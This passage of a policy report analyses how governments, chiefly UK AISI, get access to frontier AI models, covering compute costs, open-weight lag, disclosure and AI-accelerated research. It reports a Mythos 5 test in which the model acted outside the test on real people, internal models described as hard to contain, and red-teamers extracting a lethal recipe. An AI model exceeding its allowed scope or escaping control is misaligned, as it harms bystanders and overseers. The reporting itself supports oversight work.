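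The administration has not published the framework. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the framework's details were confidential. Hiding the tests themselves is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to basic facts such as which companies take part, how many models the government has examined and whether a developer has ever refused.

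It is also uncertain how voluntary the arrangements are. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which organisations got early access to their most capable cyber models, through programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak. The government now has to approve both lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC otherwise. After June, any developer that considered refusing knew the government could use export controls against it. Its cooperation is therefore poor evidence that it defers to the government's technical judgement, since it may only be giving way to a threat.

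### How Britain lost early access and regained it

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited group of users that did not include UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

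The British government responded mildly in public. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic". The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister about the matter in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier AI.

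On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. UK AISI's co-director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

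A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern if a new model can find flaws in American networks, though it explains a delay better than distrust of a close ally's testers. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of Mythos and Fable before release and of Astra earlier that month. Both can be true only if American officials had always finished their own tests first and no one had mentioned this order.

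It isn't certain how far Anthropic was acting on its own. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's order led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. But the date of the request is not public, and OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra the same week Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have been more cautious because it had already been under an export control order that kept its models from all foreign nationals. Alternatively, the request may have reached OpenAI later.

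UK AISI had also published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 on August 4, a month before Anthropic left the institute out. Nothing on the record connects the two events. The White House's request explains the omission much better, especially since Anthropic kept working with the institute on the incident.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its position and would again let American developers give UK AISI early access to their models, after Narayan privately lobbied the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, which relayed the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

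Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain got its access back after 17 days, which is the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by about September 4, so the gap for that model was at least five weeks. It may have been longer, because Anthropic may not have shared the model when it got permission.

The same uncertainty applies to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. By then the companies were free to give them to UK AISI, and both had given it earlier models. The institute probably tested at least some of them, but there is no clear public confirmation that it did, or that it had them before release.

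### What UK AISI could still see

Losing early access limited UK AISI more for some models than for others. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had released Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna, the institute could test their safeguards with public queries. It had lost time, and probably the chance to test the models with the filters off, but it could still check some of the companies' claims about them.

Mythos 5.1 was different because Anthropic did not release it to the public, so UK AISI lacked even the shallowest kind of access, public queries. To learn what the model could do for an attacker, British officials had only Anthropic's description and whatever American agencies chose to tell them. The model was built for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the subjects on which UK AISI has the most expertise.

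Restricted releases may become more common if developers and governments think the best models are too dangerous for general use. Outside testers would then need permission to test the models that matter most. UK AISI could still test open-weight models a few months behind the frontier and estimate what the closed ones might do. This would help it follow the general trend but would not show whether a company's claim about a particular model was true.

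The episode also complicates the forecast that governments will catch up. UK AISI had the same staff, budget and software on September 30 as on August 30. A government can build evaluation capacity over three years and lose the use of much of it in a few days because of a decision it has no part in, which in Britain's case was made by another government. The forecast's second premise, that developers will give access or governments will make them, depends on governments being on the same side, but in September one government was preventing another from getting access.

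For the US, the same events could mean more access, because companies would have to bring their models to American testers first. The US government might then close some of its knowledge gap with developers while the British government's gap grew. If American agencies shared their findings, British officials could rely on them instead of on the developers, and the companies would still lose some expert authority. But Britain, which set up its institute to provide independence, would be deferring to a foreign government whose tests are classified.

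A single short interruption is limited evidence about the future. The White House backed down within weeks of the dispute becoming public, so optimists can fairly say that the alliance worked. But the reversal depended on a minister's lobbying and gave UK AISI no right to early access. The next refusal could last longer, and could come during a crisis, when British officials would most want their own evidence.

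### Why developers may keep offering access

Developers have selfish reasons to keep working with the institutes. UK AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send one system thousands of automated questions and prompts, until the system gave a recipe for a lethal mixture and a list of the equipment needed. Few companies could easily hire people who can do this and also know which answers are dangerous. UK AISI offers this testing to several developers.

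The companies' behaviour suggests that they value the institutes' testing. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their American agreements instead of letting them lapse, and Google DeepMind signed a new research memorandum with UK AISI. When a company lists an institute's findings in a system card, it admits to flaws but also shows customers that the government tested its model.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how much a developer can learn about its own model from a government test. Anthropic had lent UK AISI the model with its safeguards off, and the institute gave it a capture-the-flag challenge with access to the real internet. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic studied the records of all nine runs and published its findings in October, on the same day that an independent report appeared on UK AISI's website.

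British ministers can also hint that they may make access compulsory. In his August interview, Narayan said the government would "of course" look at regulation if it seemed a way to secure the right mechanism. A developer that expects refusal to lead to a law on access has a reason to keep sharing models voluntarily, so that it can say the voluntary system works.

These incentives are strong for some kinds of access and weak for others. A company gains when testers find a hole in its safeguards, because it can close the hole. It gains little by explaining how it trained the model, and the explanation could reach a competitor. This may be why UK AISI has had access to unfiltered models but not to training information. If so, developers will probably keep granting access without ever sharing what they know about the questions where their knowledge advantage is largest.

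Developers also need UK AISI less than they once did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American nonprofits. A developer that can get similar tests from CAISI, the NSA or a private evaluator loses less by leaving the British institute out, and an American agency can also offer the goodwill of the government that controls exports, which UK AISI can't. To make UK AISI less dependent on early access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI evaluators and do more research on subjects such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. Another refusal would then harm the institute less, but ministers still wouldn't gain a view of an unreleased model.

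The September dispute was a poor test of developers' willingness to give access. Both companies probably still wanted their models tested, but at least one went along with the White House anyway. Self-interest is a reason to think companies will seldom withhold access by choice, but they may still do so when their own government asks.

### The institute's letter to the prime minister

UK AISI warned the British government about a subject to which the institute has little direct access. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026, and he published their four-page letter the next day. He also read two passages to a committee of MPs, and one of its members published them in a transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

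In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

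UK AISI can support the point about safety methods largely from its own work, since it has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. The claim about faster development is harder for it to check. Testers can measure how well a model writes code or designs experiments, and rapid improvement would suggest that research inside the companies could speed up too. But to know how much faster a developer's own research has become, the institute would need to see how the developer's staff and models work. It probably relied partly on what companies published or told it, and the companies know far more about this than it does.

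Burnham told the committee that his position came from the institute and from direct conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, some of whose people had said that intervention was needed. His reliance on the companies is easier to defend than if they had asked to be left alone, because a company usually has little to gain by inviting controls on its own work. But he was still deferring to developers on a question that a government institute could not settle.

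Burnham proposed four principles, one of which would give outsiders much deeper access by having independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. Another principle would have developers tell governments and the public what they know and report incidents quickly. Neither principle binds companies yet, and Burnham hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to win international support.

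Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The evaluator had presumably seen the full evidence and could reach its own judgement, but the redactions stopped readers from checking it. An agreement to put government experts inside a company would therefore have to settle what they may tell ministers and the public, as well as what they may see.

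## The cost of frontier training and the reach of public computing

A government that trained its own frontier models could examine them without asking a company, and its staff would know what went into them. No government has announced such a model, and the usual explanation is cost. The forecast that developers' advantage will widen correctly assumes that training costs grow faster than public budgets, but those costs are a much bigger obstacle to building frontier models than to testing them.

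### What a frontier training run costs

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released the model in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Some newer models probably took more computation to train, but their developers have not published enough for outsiders to be sure.

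xAI did not publish these figures either. Epoch AI began with what the company had disclosed about its previous model, Grok 3, and made an assumption about how far it had scaled up. This gave 246 million H100-hours, one H100-hour being an hour's work by Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI then worked out the cost in two ways. It multiplied the hours by a rental price of about $2, and separately it added the cost of electricity to the share of the chips' purchase price that the run used up. Both methods gave $490 million. Their agreement is reassuring about prices, but it cannot confirm the number of hours, since both methods start from it. Epoch AI warns that this number is very uncertain because xAI's statements are often vague.

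When a developer discloses even less, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. This inference will be wrong if the company has found a more efficient way to train, a discovery it would want to keep secret. If developers become more secretive, outsiders will know less about both how frontier training works and what it costs.

The growth rates are better established than the cost of any one model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Costs grow more slowly because a dollar buys about 49 per cent more chip performance each year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues had earlier found that hardware and energy costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Individual models can depart from the trend. OpenAI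 used less computing power for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included.

If the largest training run cost $490 million in 2025 and costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, it would cost about $1.7 billion in 2026, $6 billion in 2027 and $21 billion in 2028. A rich country could pay for one of these runs but would find it much harder to pay for a new one every year.

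The final run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Companies use most of their research computing for experiments, artificial training data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If xAI's share was close to OpenAI's, the research behind Grok 4 used about $5 billion of computing. A government could save money by copying methods that already work, and Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to do the same. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

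### The main public programmes

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and small companies free time on public supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a second, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard. The resource has since begun offering time on a third, Zenith, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call for applications was oversubscribed.

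With so many users, each gets little computing time. If all the chips ran all year and 1,000 projects shared them equally, each project would get about 48,000 chip-hours. Some projects get far more. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a 2026 call with awards of up to 1.4 million chip-hours, but even that is less than 0.6 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. According to DSIT (2026), the government has committed over £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

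The US National AI Research Resource mostly connects researchers with computers, data and models that other organisations own. It had reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The National Science Foundation is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. The foundation has also paid for Horizon, a supercomputer with 4,000 Nvidia chips at the University of Texas. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes it as the country's most powerful academic supercomputer.

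The European Union and its partner countries run their supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories" that support start-ups and small companies. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories" (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion. Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful existing AI factory. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the gigafactories running within 18 months. It has since moved one of its two deadlines to February 2027 because member states needed more time to settle their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence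 Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

The Department of Energy leads the largest American programme, the Genesis Mission, which links the department's national laboratories with universities and companies. Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a first group of 278 projects. The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, went into service in November 2026, according to Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Two more are planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice will have 100,000, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing centre, describes both as still in early development.

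These programmes exist mainly to help scientists and businesses use AI. The Genesis Mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. A large public computer helps a government evaluate AI only if the government's testers get time on it, and they would have to compete for that time with scientists who study fusion, proteins and the weather.

### How long Isambard-AI would need

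Suppose the British government gave all of Isambard-AI to one task, repeating Grok 4's final training run. The calculation needs five assumptions:

1. The run takes 246 million H100-hours, as Epoch AI estimates.
2. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips does as much work as one H100. This is reasonable, because each contains a graphics processor of the same generation.
3. Every chip works day and night, without breakdowns or other users.
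4. The chips spend as much of their time on useful calculation as xAI's did.
5. The team already has the data and the method, and gets everything right the first time.

Dividing 246 million by 5,448 gives about 45,150 hours, or 1,881 days. Isambard-AI would need a little over five years.

The fourth assumption may be too generous. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for a chip as fast as the H100. At that speed, 246 million chip-hours would allow about 8.8 × 10^26 operations, so xAI would have needed about 57 per cent of the peak to complete 5 × 10^26. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training. At 35 per cent, Isambard-AI would need more than eight years to do the same number of operations. xAI may have used faster, less precise arithmetic, which Isambard-AI could also use, or one of Epoch AI's two estimates may be wrong.

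The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the machine's AI performance as over 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, the run would in theory take only nine months. However, the figure is almost four times the peak speed in Denain and Wu's formula, so it presumably refers to less precise arithmetic. It also leaves out the time that chips spend waiting for data.

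Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, so no developer would train one model for five years. To finish Grok 4's run in nine months, Britain would need about 37,000 H100s, nearly seven times as many as Isambard-AI has.

The table repeats the calculation for other machines, again counting each chip as one H100 unless the source gives an H100 equivalent. Horizon, Equinox and Solstice use Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster than the H100, so the times listed for them are upper limits. The size of the French bid comes from Lockwood, and the size of SpaceXAI's data centre, the largest known, comes from Epoch AI.

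| Machine | Status | Chips | Time for Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, Texas | Open to early users | 4,000 | Up to 7 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | In use | 5,448 | 5.2 years |
| Equinox, Argonne | In development | 10,000 | Up to 2.8 years |
| Solstice, Argonne | In development | 100,000 | Up to 103 days |
| French gigafactory bid | Proposed | Equal to 288,000 H100s | 36 days |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | In use | Equal to 1.5 million H100s | 7 days |

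Solstice or a large gigafactory could therefore easily handle a training run of Grok 4's size, but frontier runs will be larger by the time they open. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the largest in 2028 will be 125 times the size of Grok 4's, and the French machine would need about 12 years to complete one. Britain's plan to expand its public computing resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030 would increase it about 1.8-fold a year.

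Frontier growth could slow around 2027, when Epoch AI expects training times to reach the nine-month limit. Longer training times have supplied about a third of the increase in scale since 2018. Developers might make up the difference by using more chips, and they already have far more than governments do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 320 times the capacity of Isambard-AI. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes.

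### Chips, clouds and models from the same companies

Governments buy most of these machines from a few American companies. Nvidia supplied the chips for Isambard-AI and Horizon, and will supply those for Equinox and Solstice, which it is building with Oracle. The EU presents its gigafactories as "sovereign" infrastructure, but the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can get hardware, according to CDE Almería. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the government "is not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them, according to GovCIO Media.

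Depending on a chipmaker is a fairly mild problem for a government that wants to test models. Nvidia could refuse to sell it next year's chips, but the ones already in Bristol would keep working. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on suppliers, since they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three companies, along with Meta and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

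Free access to clouds and models makes researchers depend more closely on the companies that provide it. The private partners in the US research resource include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). The resource's users can also apply for credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). The Genesis Mission's partners have promised more than $800 million, including computing credits, cloud services and access to models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A researcher who tests a model with donated credits can continue only as long as the company provides them.

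### Where researchers work

Computing power also affects who becomes an expert. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They argued that companies' control of data, computing power and talent gave them growing influence over what the whole field studied.

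Later figures show no shift back to universities. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, about 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2022, and 20 per cent went to universities. The 2025 edition found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024. The top three models in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in mid-September 2026 also came from companies: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

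The PhD figures cover first jobs, so they don't count later moves to a university or an institute such as UK AISI, but they still describe the pool from which governments recruit. An official who wants a second opinion on how a frontier model was trained will find few people with recent experience who have never worked for a developer. More people can advise on how to test a model, because a tester doesn't need to have trained anything on that scale.

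### Testing without frontier-scale computing

Running a test costs very little compared with training the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at the institute's 32-step cyber range cost roughly $85 at advertised prices. Ten attempts would cost about $850, and Grok 4's training run cost more than half a million times that. The institute spends more on the people who design the range and interpret the results. Governments can therefore check a claim with far less computing power than developers have.

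Open-weight models let outsiders go further by retraining them, removing their safeguards or studying their inner workings. The work of UK AISI's Model Transparency team depends partly on having the weights. Small organisations can test these models too. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

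Public machines are also large enough for research on smaller models. One project on Isambard-AI studies how to train AI agents to be secure and how easily an attacker can corrupt them. A team can train many small models in slightly different ways and compare them, which would be far too expensive at the frontier. But a larger model may behave differently, and only someone with access to one can check.

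On nuclear weapons, the government's advantage comes from classified knowledge and depends little on computing power. The NNSA, Anthropic's partner on nuclear safeguards, oversees laboratories that have designed and maintained nuclear weapons for decades. Their experts only need to question a model to judge whether its answers would help someone build a bomb.

The weapons laboratories also have large computers of their own. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two more, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos using Nvidia technology, according to NNSA (2026). Experts there could run an open-weight model on such machines and ask it classified questions. Argonne already runs several language models for scientists on its systems. To use a closed model, a laboratory would need the developer to provide the weights or set up a secure copy.

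### How far open-weight models trail

How useful open-weight models are to governments depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. UK AISI measured this lag in hacking ability by finding the most recent closed models that the best open ones could match and counting the months between their release dates.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from some that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to others that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

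The second test used the 32-step range, with the same limits as the Mythos Preview tests. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. Together, the two tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's internal tests.

UK AISI treats the result from the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot always tell why a model got stuck. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. The figures apply only to hacking, and outsiders cannot check the 2025 estimate because the institute has not fully published the tests behind it.

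The gap may have stopped narrowing. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure does not prove that the gap has grown.

A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the range's 32 steps (CAISI, 2026). Opus 4.6, which was five months older, had averaged 16, so Kimi K3's lag was about what UK AISI had estimated. But the best American models by then averaged 28.5 steps. On another test, which used flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, those models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Mythos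 Preview and GPT-5.5 had advanced the frontier sharply in the spring, and UK AISI warned that its measured lag could not show whether open models would make the same jump on the same schedule.

CAISI released the results of the joint test on July 23, a month after the administration had stopped it from publishing its model assessments. The restriction had either eased by then or did not cover this Chinese model.

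The lag is most useful to officials as a warning. When a closed model shows a new hacking ability, they can assume that criminals may have something similar, without safeguards, within about half a year, and can tell banks and hospitals how long they have to prepare. Officials can also check developers' general claims later. If a company says in April that models can now attack a corporate network on their own, a government without access to the company's model may be able to test an open one of similar ability by the autumn. A developer that often exaggerated or understated its models' abilities would risk being found out.

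That check comes too late to inform the decision whether to release the closed model. It also doesn't test the closed model's safeguards, which are specific to one company's product. The count starts when a closed model is announced or released, so if the developer has already used it internally for several months, the real gap between what governments can study freely and what the company has is longer.

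The lag also depends on decisions outside the British and American governments' control. The open-weight models closest to the frontier in these tests, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, all come from Chinese companies. If those companies kept their best models closed, by choice or on Beijing's orders, testers in London and Washington would have to rely on older open models, which would fall further behind the frontier every month.

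## Unreleased models, training secrets and the means of forcing disclosure

Open-weight models don't help a government learn about a model that a company has never announced. The forecast that developers' advantage will widen assumes that companies are disclosing less about their training and keeping their strongest models to themselves. There is good evidence that companies have strong unreleased models, but weaker evidence of a general decline in disclosure. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers to disclose more, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

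### What developers publish about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose to the public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and its use. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

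The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people used their models. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a government reading a company's test scores can't rule out that the questions were in the training data.

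The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues introduced new indicators in 2025 and scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from asking companies to submit reports, which led them to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Anthropic, which didn't submit a report in 2025, fell by 5 points, and Google fell by 6. The new indicators or a lack of effort could explain losses of that size, but they less easily explain the falls of 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Some companies clearly stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

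The index is therefore clear evidence that training is opaque, but weaker evidence that it is becoming more opaque at the companies closest to the frontier. IBM's score suggests that most of the information could be public, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and probably has less to lose than OpenAI if a rival learns its methods. The index also covers only each company's flagship model (in 2025, Claude 4 for Anthropic and o3 for OpenAI), so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing anything about its unreleased models.

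### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use some models that outsiders cannot buy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July 15, 2026, includes an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the strongest model it had given to anyone outside the company.

By November the gap seems to have been much larger. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could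 slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

If the employees' description, "far more powerful", is even roughly right, UK AISI's measurements of released models greatly understate what existing models can do. The phrase is vaguer than a test score, however, and employees who fear a model may describe it in strong terms. Most government testing also depends on a model being released, so a company that kept its best models for its own use would remove the occasion for testing them.

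Internal use carries its own risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission, which no customer would get, to read the company's code, write new code and start training runs.

The paper mainly argues that regulators face a circular problem with hidden models. A regulator normally decides whether an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To decide whether a hidden model falls under its authority, it needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But it cannot demand those facts until it has established its authority. The paper's example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced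 in Congress in 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. Its main penalty would be a ban on deploying the model outside the company, so a developer that only used its model internally could ignore the law for years unless an employee reported it.

The argument is strongest for a company that regulators have never heard of, but only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and officials know who they are. Outsiders can estimate how many chips each one has, employees talk to journalists, and Anthropic has told the public that Model 2 exists. Officials can therefore be fairly sure that the leading developers have unreleased models. They are much less able to find out what those models can do, or whether a company has started to rely on one for work that could cause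 harm.

### AI that speeds up its makers' research

The use that matters most for developers' advantage is research on the next model. The fullest outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and studies their risks. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

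METR publicly relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this scale 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

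When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, that would mean AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the effect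 on messier work is uncertain.

Outsiders could not have seen this acceleration clearly in released models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration is much harder to explain away when the internal models are included.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One of its newest models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational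 investment.

Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a rather different account. In an interview that The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, DeepMind may have needed AI's help just to keep its progress steady. The situation may also have changed after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have described his products more enthusiastically than his researchers would.

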